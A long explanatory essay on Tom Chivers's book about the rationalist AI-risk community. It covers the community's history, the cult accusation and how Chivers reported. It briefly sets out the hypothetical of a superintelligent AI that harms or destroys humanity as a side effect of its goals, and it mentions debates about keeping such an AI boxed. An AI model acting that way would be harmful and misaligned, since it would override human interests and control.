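# Sympathetic books by journalists who reported from inside the rationalist AI-risk community

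## The rationalists and the reporters who wrote books about them

The rationalists are a loose community of people who want to think more clearly. They meet online at LessWrong and in person, with the largest group in and around Berkeley, California. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky drew them together in the 2000s with a long series of essays on reasoning. Many of them share the community's central worry, AI risk, which is the danger that machines more capable than people will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. This worry seemed eccentric in the 2000s, but governments and AI companies now discuss it openly.

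Journalists have covered the rationalists for well over a decade, mostly in articles and often skeptically. A few gained access to the community's meetups, offices and shared houses, and wrote books that treated its ideas fairly. The main example is *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019) by the British science journalist Tom Chivers, who asked whether the community was a cult and concluded that it was merely odd. How far to trust that conclusion depends on who the rationalists are and what kind of reporting Chivers did.

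### From mailing lists to Berkeley

The community grew out of the email lists of the 1990s, where futurists such as the Extropians discussed living indefinitely and building machines smarter than their makers. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first version of Yudkowsky's essay "Staring into the Singularity" to November 1996. His own mailing list, SL4 (for "Shock Level Four"), started in 2000, followed by a nonprofit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky did not yet fear advanced AI, and in the comments under John Maxwell's *Cult impressions of Less Wrong/SI*, one member recalled him saying that saving the world had once just meant building it as quickly as possible.

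According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky found the people on SL4 exasperating, tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in), and withdrew to work on AI safety directly. When that went more slowly than hoped, Yudkowsky decided to teach the reasoning skills that the research seemed to require, until a self-sustaining culture could produce researchers without its founder. The essays appeared from 2006 on Overcoming Bias, a blog that Yudkowsky wrote with the economist Robin Hanson, and readers came to call them the Sequences. In February 2009 Yudkowsky used them to start LessWrong. The site was meant partly as a training ground for people who would work on AI, though a newcomer could easily have taken it for a self-improvement forum with an unusual amount of probability theory.

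Many of the community's members discovered it through Yudkowsky's fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which he published chapter by chapter from 2010 to 2015. In a 2013 survey, a quarter of LessWrong's readers said they had found the site through it. Rice notes that several of MIRI's larger donors also first came across the institute this way.

By then the community was moving offline. Members had already set up Benton House, which Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* calls the first rationalist group house. A group house is a home that several members share and that often doubles as a social center. Mike Blume, who lived in Benton House, told Brennan that he arrived depressed and unemployed, and that he got up in the morning to learn programming because the whole reachable future seemed to depend on it. Around 2012 the Center for Applied Rationality,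 or CFAR, spun off from MIRI to run workshops on reasoning techniques. Soon afterwards many core members stopped posting on LessWrong. Some were busy with the growing Bay Area scene, and others had left for their own blogs, the most popular of which was Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex. Activity on LessWrong bottomed out in 2016 and 2017, so anyone studying the rationalists only online in those years would have missed much of the community.

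Effective altruism, the movement to do the most good by evidence and calculation, shares people and funding with the rationalist community. In a 2014 survey of effective altruists, 31 percent said they had first heard of the movement through LessWrong, though by 2020 the figure had fallen to about 8 percent. Roughly a fifth of the 3,060 LessWrong users who answered a 2016 survey called themselves effective altruists. That same year Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to the movement, awarded CFAR just over $1 million for two years and MIRI $500,000. Rice records that in making the MIRI grant, Open Philanthropy admitted "strong reservations" about the technical research it had reviewed.

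### What they fear, and why people said "cult"

The argument for AI risk does not require a malevolent machine. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, starts from I. J. Good's 1965 proposal that a machine smart enough to improve itself would keep finding further improvements and would soon leave human intelligence far behind. Yudkowsky added two premises, which the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) published with a reply. The first, which Caplan accepted, is that intelligence can serve any goal, so a very capable AI need not be kind. The second is that an AI can have a reason to harm people without any ill will, because people stand in the way of things it could use. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips, for example, could use the atoms in a human body. Yudkowsky's best-known aphorism begins "The AI does not hate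 you, nor does it love you" and adds that the AI could use your atoms for something else. Chivers took the first six words for a title. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Book Review* (2019), compares the outcome to what humans did to the woolly mammoth as a byproduct of pursuing other things.

People who expect the end of the world, and think they may be among the few able to prevent it, are going to be called a cult. The rationalists gave people other reasons to use the word. They revered their founder, Yudkowsky, and LessWrong's introductory page told newcomers that some readers considered his Sequences "the most important work they have ever read". They had a private vocabulary, including "updating", "inferential distance" and "ugh field", which Sheon Han says in *Rat Traps* have become clichés through overuse. Many of them lived together. Some were polyamorous, having several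 partners with everyone's knowledge, and Yudkowsky said so in the author's notes to his Harry Potter story, to the discomfort of members who cared about the cause's public image.

The suspicion that LessWrong was a cult arose early. MIRI still went by its old name when Maxwell noticed that typing "less wrong c" into Google brought up "less wrong cult". Maxwell thought nobody was making the charge seriously and proposed some changes to the introductory pages. Others in the discussion had doubts that rewording those pages would not resolve. A member posting as cousin_it argued that if LessWrong failed to make people more successful in ordinary life but converted many of them to the cause of safe AI, it was probably teaching something other than rationality. Wei Dai, a veteran of the 1990s lists, described staying at the institute's house for about a week and coming away with more altruistic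 values, an effect that mostly wore off. Friends often influence each other this way, but a worried parent would still want to know about it.

In July 2012 the *New York Observer* ran a long feature on the New York rationalists and their circle that said plenty about their sex lives. In a LessWrong thread called *Article about LW*, members disagreed about whether the paper had mocked them or let them off lightly. One complained that the reporter had attended a private party and talked to guests without telling them she was a reporter. Several wrote "phyg" instead of "cult", shifting each letter thirteen places in the alphabet to avoid writing the word itself. Another commenter said the groups in Berkeley and New York were different in kind from those almost everywhere else. Members from Toronto, London and Edinburgh did not recognize themselves in the article.

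Yudkowsky had anticipated the problem in his 2007 essay *Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult*, which opens with a story about Wikipedia's administrators by Cade Metz, who later wrote about the rationalists too. Yudkowsky argued that any group with an unusual goal slides toward cultishness unless its members keep working against it, just as a house warms up once the air conditioning goes off. He thought that calling the cause "rationality" gave no protection, and that it was more useful to ask how much cultishness a group has, and where, than whether it is a cult. One exasperated member told Maxwell that such essays had started the cult talk, because outsiders saw "rationality" and "cult" together and drew the obvious conclusion, but Maxwell found that implausible.

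Some of the name-calling had little to do with how the rationalists lived. David Wood (2019), in *Superintelligence, Rationality, and the Race to Save the World*, describes critics who first dismiss the argument about AI and then look for defects in the people who make it, in the extreme case calling them a cult. Wood shares the rationalists' worry, so his description is partisan. But it identifies a real confusion, since whether the belief is correct and whether the group is a cult are separate questions.

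A person could know about the doomsday belief, the founder, the jargon, the houses and the polyamory without knowing what happens to a member who disagrees or wants to leave. That is a question about coercive control, which means using isolation, threats, dependence or punishment to keep people obedient or stop them from leaving. Anyone can read about the doomsday belief on the website, but finding out about any pressure between housemates takes somebody who goes inside or has left.

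### What makes an insider-access book

An insider-access book meets three conditions. Its author is a reporter from outside the community. The author had long access, meaning repeated time in the community's gatherings, homes or workplaces. And the author treats the community's ideas as possibly true, putting as much work into examining whether its members are right as into describing what they are like.

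Each condition shuts out some worthwhile writing. The *Observer*'s reporter was an outsider, but a party is not long access. Han read rationalist blogs for years, took them seriously enough to be disappointed in them, and never felt moved to go to a meetup. Brennan had better access than any visitor could hope for, with former partners and "the dad of my kid's best friend" among the interviewees, and for exactly that reason was no outsider. Brennan says so openly, and adds that the community is often hostile to people who are. (All three were writing articles in any case.)

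Chivers meets all three conditions, though not equally well. The clearest is the willingness to think that the rationalists might be right. In a passage reprinted by the blog Marginal Revolution (2019), Chivers doubts that AI will definitely destroy humanity but does not think the prospect unlikely enough to ignore, and sees a "small but non-negligible probability" that later generations will credit Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom with having saved the world. Aaronson thought this willingness was the book's chief merit, since nearly every other outsider had judged how quirky or offensive the ideas were and hardly anyone had considered whether they were true.

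Aaronson reports that Chivers talked in person with many of the notable figures in the Bay Area and beyond, but that Yudkowsky agreed only to answer technical questions, over Skype. That gap is awkward because a reader who wants to know whether a group is a cult will want to know about its founder first.

Whether Chivers counts as an outsider depends partly on where the community's edge is. Peter McCluskey, mostly an insider since 2012 by his own description, called him a "quasi-outsider" in *Book review*. Chivers called Aaronson a member of the community, but Aaronson had for years not considered himself one and had disliked its "cultier aspects". With a border this vague, it is more sensible to ask what a writer stood to lose by being unkind, and Chivers had a career in national journalism that did not depend on the rationalists. Still, the three conditions are hard to meet together, because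 reporters become less like outsiders the longer they stay and the harder they work at the arguments. Aaronson expected the main complaint about Chivers to be that the author "must simply be a closet rationalist himself". A reporter who kept enough distance to escape that complaint would have written a different kind of book.

Kevin Roose, Nate Silver and Cade Metz have reported on many of the same people while writing about larger subjects, but each meets only some of the conditions. The forerunner is Mark O'Connell's *To Be a Machine* (2017), a skeptical and often funny account of the transhumanists, who hope to overcome the limits of the human body with technology. AI-risk researchers are one of several groups O'Connell visits.

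### Chivers and the publication of the book

Chivers came to the subject as a general science reporter. According to the biography in World of Books' *Books by Tom Chivers*, Chivers spent seven years at the *Telegraph* and three at BuzzFeed before going freelance in 2018, and won the Royal Statistical Society's award for statistical excellence in journalism that year. The novelist Terry Pratchett once called Chivers "far too nice to be a journalist". Chivers also had some background in academic philosophy, which Aaronson credits for the book's patience with thought experiments about torture and the price of a life. After the book came out, Chivers won a second Royal Statistical Society award in 2020 and the Association of British Science Writers' Science Writer of the Year award in 2021, according to Hachette's biography.

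The London publisher Weidenfeld & Nicolson bought Chivers's book in September 2017 after a three-way auction, while he was still BuzzFeed's science correspondent. The Bookseller's report of the sale gave the title as *The Rationalists: Artificial Intelligence and the Geeks Who Want to Save the World*. The community was the selling point from the start. Paul Murphy, the editor who bought the book, said that other books about AI tended to concentrate on the technology and its economic impact. Weidenfeld & Nicolson's parent group, Orion (2019), told readers that this one would not try to guess how many of them would lose their jobs.

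The hardback came out on June 13, 2019, on the schedule announced at the sale, as *The AI Does Not Hate You*. The subtitle on its cover is *Superintelligence, Rationality and the Race to Save the World*, but library catalogs also list the Weidenfeld & Nicolson hardback with the subtitle *The Rationalists and Their Quest to Save the World*. The paperback went on sale on January 7, 2021, retitled *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy*, with a new subtitle that brought back the "geeks" of the working title.

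## How Tom Chivers reported the book

### From a book review to a book deal

Chivers came to the rationalists by reviewing Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) for the *Telegraph*. He had never considered AI risk before he read it. In Clearer Thinking's *Are you a wamb or a nerd?* (2022), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg, Chivers recalls that many reviewers joked about the Terminator films and missed Bostrom's point that a machine can do exactly what it was told and still not do what anybody wanted. Paul Crowley, a rationalist who worked at Google, emailed Chivers to say that Chivers had understood the point.

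Crowley suggested some reading. Chivers enjoyed an essay by Yudkowsky about consciousness, moved on to Slate Star Codex, and finished the Sequences around 2015. He was at "peak obsession" with the blogs in 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Chivers wrote about the match for BuzzFeed, borrowing an argument from one of Yudkowsky's Facebook posts that Go needs something like intuition, so a machine that wins at it is a sign of progress toward more general AI. A literary agent had been buying him lunches and telling him to write a book, and after the AlphaGo piece suggested the rationalists as a subject. Chivers agreed, partly because he already knew so much about them that a lot of the work would be easy.

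Chivers had been a fond reader of the community for a couple of years before he reported on it. He already knew how the rationalists described themselves, while most journalists know little about a strange group when they start reporting on it and have to be talked out of their first impression.

BuzzFeed UK was cutting jobs late in 2017, soon after Chivers sold the book. He took voluntary redundancy because he had a book to write and might have lost the job anyway, he explained in a question session on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2021. He also told the forum that he was mainly an opinion writer and did not usually spend his time "huntin' down leads and meeting anonymous sources in underground car parks". In the book, too, he set out to understand an argument and the people who believed it rather than to conduct an investigation.

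### Getting people to talk

Chivers flew to California, rented a gloomy Airbnb over a Berkeley nightclub and asked rationalists for interviews. He told Clearer Thinking that "a few people were kind enough to do that", but he doesn't give a more exact number.

Chivers was open about his research, unlike the *Observer*'s reporter, whose secrecy had annoyed people in 2012. He posted on the Slate Star Codex subreddit under his real name, said he was writing a book about the community and invited questions. Some members suggested meetups he could come to. Another told people to stay away because the book would be a hatchet job. Scott Alexander replied that he had spoken to Chivers, who seemed reasonable, and offered to bet $1,000, payable to charity, that the book would not be a hatchet job. A couple of years later the doubter conceded and agreed to pay.

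Chivers found this touching, but it also shows how he gained access to the community. Crowley had introduced him to its writing, and now its most popular blogger had vouched for him in public. A reporter with references like these will more easily meet people who trust his referees than people who don't.

Most of the available detail about the interviews comes from Chivers's later recollections and from readers who quote the book at length on Goodreads, which lists it under its working title, *The Rationalists* (2019). In Berkeley he met Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI. She noticed that he had given two incompatible reasons for writing the book and asked which one he meant. Buck Shlegeris, a young MIRI employee, told him that a book on the topic could be good, and that he was confident he could write it himself "if I could jump into your body". Chivers also interviewed Anna Salamon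 of CFAR, who has a large part in the book's ending. A senior rationalist met him but refused to go on the record. The man worried that AI risk, like IQ, would become the subject of endless political arguments with little connection to the science, and he doubted that a group of nerdy white Californians were its best advocates.

Chivers also went to meetups in Berkeley and London, where the lack of small talk amazed him. He would expect people to ask after each other's children, but they would go straight to AI risk or whether we live in a simulation. His jokes fell flat. Members spent about an hour of the 90-minute London meetup agreeing on rules for the discussion, such as holding a ball before you speak.

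Dan Elton, a regular at LessWrong meetups who reviewed the book on Goodreads, thought Chivers had done little more than meet a few people in the Bay Area and attend one meetup in Britain. That is slightly unfair, since by Chivers's account he went to meetups on both sides of the Atlantic. Elton's main complaint, that Chivers should have spent more time in the community and gone to its parties, is reasonable. Chivers saw people who had agreed to talk to a journalist or had come to an event open to one, and he stayed in an Airbnb rather than a group house.

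### Why journalists and rationalists misread each other

The suspicion surprised Chivers more than anything else about the rationalists, and at the time it hurt. He spends much of the Clearer Thinking interview explaining it with an idea from the Swedish blogger John Nerst. Nerst noticed that people talk about nerds as deviating from the norm, when there must be just as many people who differ from the average in the other direction, whom he called "wambs". Nerds are more interested in ideas than in people and would rather be correct than keep the peace, while wambs have the opposite preferences.

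Nerst also wrote about "decoupling", which means judging whether a claim is true without regard to its context. Suppose somebody says that the German army was efficient in the first years of the Second World War. A nerd takes this as a point about organization and may ask what other organizations could learn from it, while a wamb hears praise for Nazis. Chivers thinks that journalism is "a very wamby career choice" and that the rationalists are about as nerdy as groups get, so a conversation between a journalist and a rationalist is likely to go wrong.

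Rationalists can't predict which of their remarks will be attacked. They say many things in the same spirit, and then one of them ends up in a newspaper and ruins their month. So they learn to say nothing to journalists, which Chivers considers a rational kind of paranoia. Greenberg suggested that rationalists are also wary of journalists because they spend an interview explaining their ideas, and then the article is about their weirdest social customs. Chivers admitted that he too had put polyamory in the book, since it was a real feature of the community and hard to leave out.

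This is a convincing explanation of why interviews go badly, but it explains bad press less well, because it treats every hostile article as a failure of translation. A journalist can understand exactly what somebody meant and still object to it, as Chivers knew. He told the Effective Altruism Forum that the common belief that journalists are out to destroy people was incomplete rather than wrong. When he wrote about charities that promote quack treatments for autism, he said, he fully intended to damage them. He had no such intention toward the rationalists. "It would be extremely easy for me to write a book mocking them", he writes in a passage quoted on Goodreads, and adds that he doesn't want to.

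His decision made him friends, and by 2022 he was going for drinks with people he had met through the book. One of them told him that everybody had been nervous about it beforehand. Chivers felt he had been "slightly welcomed into it by not doing a hatchet job". During the dispute between the *New York Times* and Slate Star Codex, he felt protective of the rationalists, but he still called himself a sympathetic outsider who translates the good parts for everyone else. The friendships mostly came after publication, so they cannot explain what he wrote in 2019, though he must have had some idea what sort of book the rationalists would welcome.

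### How much came from the archive

Most of the book is about ideas, and most of those ideas were already online. In Barnes & Noble's copy of the table of contents, the four parts on AI and on the rationalists' methods of reasoning run from page 33 to page 182, out of roughly 270 pages of text. The book's account of how the rationalists live is much shorter, and the chapter on it, "The IRL community", takes up about ten pages. Interviews also appear in other chapters, so Chivers learned more in person than the page count suggests.

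Gavin, a Goodreads reviewer who knows the community well, told fellow insiders to skip the middle third because it paraphrases parts of the Sequences. Tom H., a more hostile reviewer on the same site, made a more serious criticism. He had the impression that Chivers usually took his criticisms of the rationalists' arguments from the same sources as the arguments, and so always had the rationalists' answer ready. This is a hazard with a community that enjoys arguing against itself, because the many objections in its archive are the ones its members found interesting.

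The archive was still worth reading, because few communities have left such a complete public record of their thinking. McCluskey, who usually avoids books by science writers, found that Chivers had read a surprising amount and had written only about things he understood. Elton learned from the book that people on the SL4 list were already arguing around 2002 about whether anyone could keep a superintelligent AI locked in a box. The archive is a much better record of what the rationalists believe than of how they treat each other at home.

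### Yudkowsky at a distance

The archive matters most for Yudkowsky, because Chivers never got a proper interview with him. Aaronson wrote in his review that Yudkowsky "apparently" took questions over Skype, and Chivers thanked him for the review in the comments without correcting this. But in 2022 Chivers told Clearer Thinking that the answers had come by email, and he is the better witness. The accounts agree on the more important point, that Yudkowsky would take only technical questions.

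Chivers describes one of these exchanges, which was about utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one with the best total consequences for everyone's well-being. Yudkowsky wrote that most people aren't smart enough to apply it case by case and should follow rules instead, and Chivers understood that this included him.

Technical questions leave out nearly everything one would want to ask the founder of a suspected cult, such as how he treats a colleague who thinks he is wrong about something important, whether anybody at MIRI can overrule him, and what he thinks he owes to people who have rearranged their lives around his essays. Chivers could ask other people about these things, and he didn't flatter Yudkowsky, whom he calls abrasive. Even so, his portrait of Yudkowsky draws mainly on Yudkowsky's writing.

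Yudkowsky dominates the book. Two of the Goodreads reviewers who liked it complained that it gave him too much space, and Gavin added that Katja Grace and several other researchers, whose work had influenced him more, got only one passing reference each. Yet Chivers had less chance to question Yudkowsky than anyone else in the book, so he had to rely on Yudkowsky's essays and posts.

### The skeptics

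Chivers looked for people who disagreed. Gavin names three skeptics Chivers interviewed and thinks all of them argued badly, so Gavin's one-line summaries may not match how they would state their own arguments.

Andrew Sabisky and David Gerard attacked the community. Sabisky, a British forecaster, called it a sex cult, and Poole (2019), in *Could AI enslave humanity before it destroys it entirely?*, quotes the same phrase from an unnamed skeptic in the book. Gerard, a British writer who has criticized the rationalists for years, called it a cult for making money. The roboticist Rodney Brooks criticized the argument about AI. In Gavin's summary, Brooks complained that none of the people who worry about AI safety had ever done any work in AI. Stuart Russell is a counterexample. He wrote a standard textbook on AI and published a book about the danger in the same year as Chivers, and Poole reviewed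 the two books together.

Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's former co-blogger, was a friendlier and more effective critic, and Chivers uses his criticism to help explain why LessWrong declined. Hanson compared the rationalists to the people at Xanadu, an early hypertext project, who "had to do everything different", down to how they held meetings and arranged their screens, because they were creative and full of themselves. Elton thought this was the strongest criticism in the book. He lists the things the rationalists had tried to reinvent, from online forums and wikis to romantic relationships, and notes Chivers's reply that plenty of Silicon Valley startups overreach and fail in the same way. McCluskey accepted Hanson's diagnosis for two failed rationalist companies, MetaMed and Arbital, but not for LessWrong, which had mostly copied sites like Reddit.

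Another interviewee worried that the rationalists were too much alike. Identical plants can all die of the same virus, he said, and people with identical personalities could all catch the same "bad meme" without noticing. Chivers needed the man's goodwill, but still asked him whether the fear of AI might be the bad meme. The man said he wasn't sure.

Gavin regretted that Chivers had not used better critics, such as the pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist, but conceded that anonymous strangers from the internet are awkward material for a popular book. But Nostalgebraist's objections were to the theory. The reviewers don't describe any of the critics they name as having lived in a group house and left unhappy, and answering a question about coercion requires that kind of witness.

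### Chivers's children and the internal double crux

Chivers tells all this in the first person and builds the story around a remark Crowley made to him, which became the title of his introduction: "I don't expect your children to die of old age". Church Times' *Mind of its own* (2019) attributes it only to "a Google engineer" and calls it an extraordinary prophecy. The remark covers both good and bad outcomes, since the children might die young because an AI kills everyone, or might not age at all because an AI has transformed human life. The rest of the book is partly Chivers's attempt to decide whether he believes it. He began as a skeptic, and by Gavin's reckoning his estimate of the chance of a catastrophe rose from less than 1 percent to about 14 percent, mainly because he deferred to surveys of AI researchers.

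The arguments had influenced Chivers's thinking more than his instincts. He could follow Bostrom's reasoning, but part of him still reacted with "yuck". In the second-to-last chapter, he takes the problem to Salamon, who leads him through a CFAR exercise called the internal double crux.

The ordinary double crux is for two people who disagree. They look for the single point on which the disagreement turns, so that if either of them is wrong about it, that person will change their mind. Chivers's example in the Clearer Thinking interview is school uniforms. If you support uniforms because you think they reduce bullying, and I can show you that they don't, you should stop supporting them, and we can argue about bullying instead of uniforms. The internal version does the same for one person who is in two minds. As Chivers describes it, it goes like this:

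1. You take a question on which you are divided and treat the two sides as two speakers. One side of Chivers accepted the case for AI risk, and the other recoiled from it.
2. The sides take turns to speak. His skeptical side said that it could picture his children's lives in a world damaged by climate change. There would be different coastlines, more storms and famines in places he doesn't visit, but his daughter might be a doctor and his son a journalist. It could not picture their lives after superintelligent AI. They might be dead, or uploaded into a computer, or kept as pets.
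3. You notice what the resistance is really about. Chivers realized that his came from a feeling that parents should be able to advise their children, and that he could not advise his about a future like that.
4. You pause and boil it down. Chivers got it down to "I'm scared for my children", and found that he was crying.

He apologized. Salamon told him kindly that she cried at about half the workshops she did.

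Through the exercise, Chivers found that his "yuck" came from fear rather than from spotting a flaw in the argument. That is a reason to trust the "yuck" less, but it isn't evidence that the argument is right, since people can be just as frightened of things that will never happen.

The scene also put Chivers in a peculiar position, because he was assessing a community that some people call a cult and one of its leading figures had just guided him to tears with one of its own techniques. He warned readers that the episode would sound "a bit mystical and self-helpy" but insisted that it wasn't. He printed all of it, so readers can judge for themselves. McCluskey thought the description excellent but estimated that it covered perhaps 3 percent of what CFAR teaches, and compared Chivers to a blind man giving a very clear account of the upper half of an elephant's trunk.

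## Chivers's case that the rationalists are odd but not a cult

Chivers asks whether the rationalists are a cult roughly two hundred pages into the book, after presenting the arguments about AI and many of the people who make them. The question opens Part 7, "The Dark Sides", which goes on to cover amateur psychoanalysis, feminism and the far right. In *Discussion thread*, a conversation about the book on LessWrong, a member responsible for the site's brand wrote that Chivers "decides 'no' after talking about the question in a sensible way".

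Chivers's main argument comes from Scott Alexander. Dan Elton, who reviewed the book on Goodreads, says it treats the cult accusation as a case of Alexander's "noncentral fallacy". People commit this fallacy when they use a word that technically fits something to borrow the feelings that typical examples arouse. Another Goodreads reviewer, Ziqin Ng, illustrates it with somebody who objects to a statue of Martin Luther King because King was a criminal. King did break the law by protesting against segregation, so it's no use denying the charge. The better reply is that people disapprove of criminals because the typical criminal is greedy and preys on the innocent, and neither was true of King.

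"Cult" works the same way. It brings to mind groups that take members' savings, cut them off from their families and punish anyone who tries to leave. The rationalists have a revered founder and a belief about the end of the world, so a determined critic can make the word fit. But if they don't do the things that make people fear cults, calling them one is misleading, even if technically defensible.

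This is a better defense than a flat denial, because Chivers can grant most of the facts his critics bring up. It also rests heavily on the factual claim that the frightening features are missing, which someone can establish only by looking at the community, not by reasoning about words.

### The founder, the doomsday and the money

The comparison with religion begins with Yudkowsky and the Sequences. Brennan points out that the essays come with an implicit promise that there is an art of thinking better, that somebody has worked it out, and that learning it will solve your problems. Chivers was drawn to them himself. He told Clearer Thinking that Yudkowsky set out to explain why AI was dangerous, found that he first had to explain what intelligence was, and ended up having to "build an entire worldview from the ground up". Chivers found this endearing, though people outside the community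 might not.

Against the charge that they are a cult, the rationalists argue with their own scripture. Hanson's gibe about founders who were full of themselves is one example. Chivers may even have overstated how much the rationalists agree. He called Yudkowsky and the rationalists "thoroughgoing utilitarians", which McCluskey thought misleading. McCluskey said leading rationalists mostly judge actions by their consequences but avoid committing to a moral theory as specific as utilitarianism, and think it right to remain uncertain about which theory is correct.

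By the time Chivers arrived, many of Yudkowsky's readers had also moved on to Alexander, whom Aaronson calls "perhaps the least culty cult leader in human history" because he constantly doubts himself and jokes at his own expense. That shift makes it hard to cast Yudkowsky as the sole prophet. All this evidence is about writers and readers, though, and anyone could have found most of it online.

Chivers does less to deny the doomsday charge than any other. After reading the book, Poole wondered whether the rationalists were "just another millenarian movement", one that expects the present world to end soon and a transformed one to replace it. Chivers responds to the charge by saying that the rationalists might be right. In the passage that Marginal Revolution reprinted, he credits them with making AI risk a subject for "sensible, grown-up people" as well as for "fringe nerds on an email list",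 and says he is glad they did.

Chivers's own estimate of the danger matters more to the cult question, because he did not take it from Yudkowsky. By Gavin's account, he got the 14 percent from surveys of technical researchers, by multiplying the 80 percent who thought that human-level AI was very likely within a century by a 17 percent chance that the result would be extremely bad. The calculation is crude, since it treats a share of researchers as a probability. But when many researchers outside a group also take its doomsday seriously, the belief is weak evidence that the group is a cult. Poole made a simpler point, that people should take a possible asteroid strike seriously no matter who warns them about it.

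Gerard's charge that the cult exists to make money is easy to understand, because Yudkowsky's essays say the world is in danger and his institute, MIRI, accepts donations to save it. But not all its donors were devotees, since Open Philanthropy had openly doubted the research it was paying for. Chivers came to take the danger seriously and still gives his own money to malaria and deworming charities, so a person can evidently accept the argument without donating to MIRI. He didn't regard MIRI as a racket, either. When he told Clearer Thinking about Alexander's bet, he hoped the winnings had gone to MIRI or to GiveWell, which recommends charities by how much good they do per dollar. This answers the charge of a swindle fairly well, but it doesn't show whether any young member in Berkeley ever felt obliged to give more than he could afford.

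### The "sex cult" and the group houses

Andrew Sabisky's accusation that the rationalists are a "sex cult" is the most memorable in the book. Chivers discusses it at such length that one Goodreads reader, Tom H., complained, and another summed up half the book as an inquiry into whether some socially inadequate people "constitute a racist sex-cult".

Chivers acknowledges that some members have several partners. Spencer Greenberg said on Clearer Thinking that polyamory was much more common among rationalists than elsewhere, but that only a minority practiced it. Chivers answered that the size of the minority depends on whom you count as a rationalist. In the book he is curious about how people manage polyamory, and remarks that "for a lot of people it would be difficult not to be jealous".

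McCluskey wrote in reply that he had felt jealousy when he lived among monogamous people, but that it "melted away" once the people around him in the Bay Area took up polyamory. He thought this was because a monogamous person who flirts with your partner might take them away from you, while a polyamorous person has no need to.

A sex cult in the usual sense has a leader who uses his authority to get sex, or followers who cannot safely refuse. Chivers is surely right that adults who have several partners with everyone's knowledge don't fit that description. Tom H. called the whole subject a red herring. Showing that polyamory isn't cultish doesn't clear the community, though, because people can be pressured in any kind of relationship.

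McCluskey's story shows how much a circle of friends can change a person's feelings. He was happy with the change, but someone who didn't want it, while all their friends and housemates did, might describe it differently.

Chivers responds to criticism of communal living mainly by arguing that the group houses are a small part of the community. He described the community to Clearer Thinking as a set of concentric circles. In the middle are people who live in Berkeley group houses and "exist entirely economically inside" the community, and on the outside are people who have read Slate Star Codex a few times. He thought most of the outer circle wouldn't call themselves rationalists.

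That is a fair reply to somebody who thinks all rationalists live in communes, but the cult question is chiefly about the people at the centre of the community. A member who gets a home, a salary and most of his friends from the same few hundred people has a lot to lose by falling out with them, even if nobody threatens him. Some members also had little to go back to. Chivers quotes Alexander describing LessWrong as an awkward mixture of Google engineers with physics PhDs and very clever, confused teenagers who hadn't fitted in at school and had decided "that this was Their Tribe Now".

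### Jargon and rudeness

Chivers's treatment of the rationalists' private vocabulary is the best reply to critics who suspect that it separates members from everyone else. He explains the terms in short chapters for newcomers, and he uses several himself because he finds them helpful. He told Clearer Thinking that he envied Nerst's talent for coining words, since a new name could make him notice something he had never thought about. The jargon can still be tiresome, but the rationalists put all their teachings on a free website, which a group that wanted to keep them from outsiders would not have done.

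Contempt for outsiders is harder to dismiss, because Chivers experienced it himself. Tom H. noticed that one rationalist after another implies Chivers isn't clever enough to write the book, a running joke he assumed was unintended. Tom H. would have sworn at them, but Chivers decided that they were being blunt rather than contemptuous. He told Clearer Thinking that he stopped taking offense after about half an hour in their company, and he even came to think this bluntness "a good way of running a social group".

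Here Chivers was reporting what he had seen and heard himself. He admits that the rationalists are awkward, that Yudkowsky is abrasive, and that the community has often overestimated its ability to do everything better than other people. These traits are unattractive, but people can be arrogant and awkward without controlling anyone.

### Whether members can disagree and leave

For the rationalists to be a noncentral case of a cult, members must be free to say the leaders are wrong and free to leave. Chivers had good evidence that they were free to disagree. He repeatedly raised objections with the people he met, including some that would have overturned their whole worldview if correct. Aaronson, who had argued with rationalists for years, recognized their reaction. He writes that they "positively relish" such challenges rather than clamming up or storming off. The interviewee who worried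 about a "bad meme" would not rule out that the fear of AI was one.

As a visitor, however, Chivers risked little by objecting, because he didn't need a job at MIRI or a room in anybody's house. Greenberg, who is friendly to the community, told him that some people are afraid to post on LessWrong because they expect others to tear their arguments to shreds. Chivers agreed that this probably happens, but said that the ideal was to reward people for admitting their mistakes, and that from the outside the rationalists seemed much better at this than most. Both could be right, since a group can welcome disagreement from confident people and still frighten everyone else into silence.

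The evidence that members can leave easily is thinner. Many had drifted away from LessWrong by 2016, and nobody seems to have pursued them. Aaronson's history also supports Chivers. He had known Hanson and Yudkowsky since the mid-2000s, kept his distance for years and then moved closer when he felt like it. But Aaronson was a professor with a life elsewhere, and people can stop reading a website without having to change where they live. For the people at the center, Chivers had to rely largely on what members chose to tell him. They may well have told him the truth, but people who are content in a group are the most likely to say that leaving it would be easy.

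### Why psychoanalysis doesn't settle the argument

The chapter after the cult question teaches, according to *Discussion thread*, that "you can't psychoanalyze your way to the truth". It criticizes the habit of explaining why the rationalists fear AI instead of asking whether they should. Gavin mentions the example of the journalist Dylan Matthews, who argued roughly that of course people in Silicon Valley think good software will save the world.

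Even if Matthews is right that people who write software are quick to believe it is the most important thing in the world because they would like it to be, it doesn't follow that they are wrong. Judging a belief by where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. Someone could just as easily say that critics dismiss AI risk because it frightens them. Chivers had found something like that in himself when his "yuck" turned out to be fear for his children.

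He is right about the logic, but motives still matter. If programmers would have worried about AI whatever the facts were, the number of worried programmers is very weak evidence of the danger. Matthews's remark can't refute the argument for AI risk, but it is a reason to examine the argument instead of counting the people who accept it.

Chivers also speculates about the rationalists' motives himself, in their favor. On Clearer Thinking he described the writer Kevin Simler's idea of "crony beliefs". A firm in a corrupt town may hire the mayor's lazy nephew to please the mayor, and people may likewise hold a belief because it keeps them on good terms with their friends. Simler suggested that the rationalists had avoided this problem by giving each other credit for reasoning well and conceding gracefully, so that their friends' approval pushes them toward the truth. Chivers said he hoped this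 was correct, then wondered whether that hope was a crony belief of his own. He was right to ask, because no account of the rationalists' motives, flattering or unflattering, can prove whether they are right.

### Far-right commenters and the 2014 dispute

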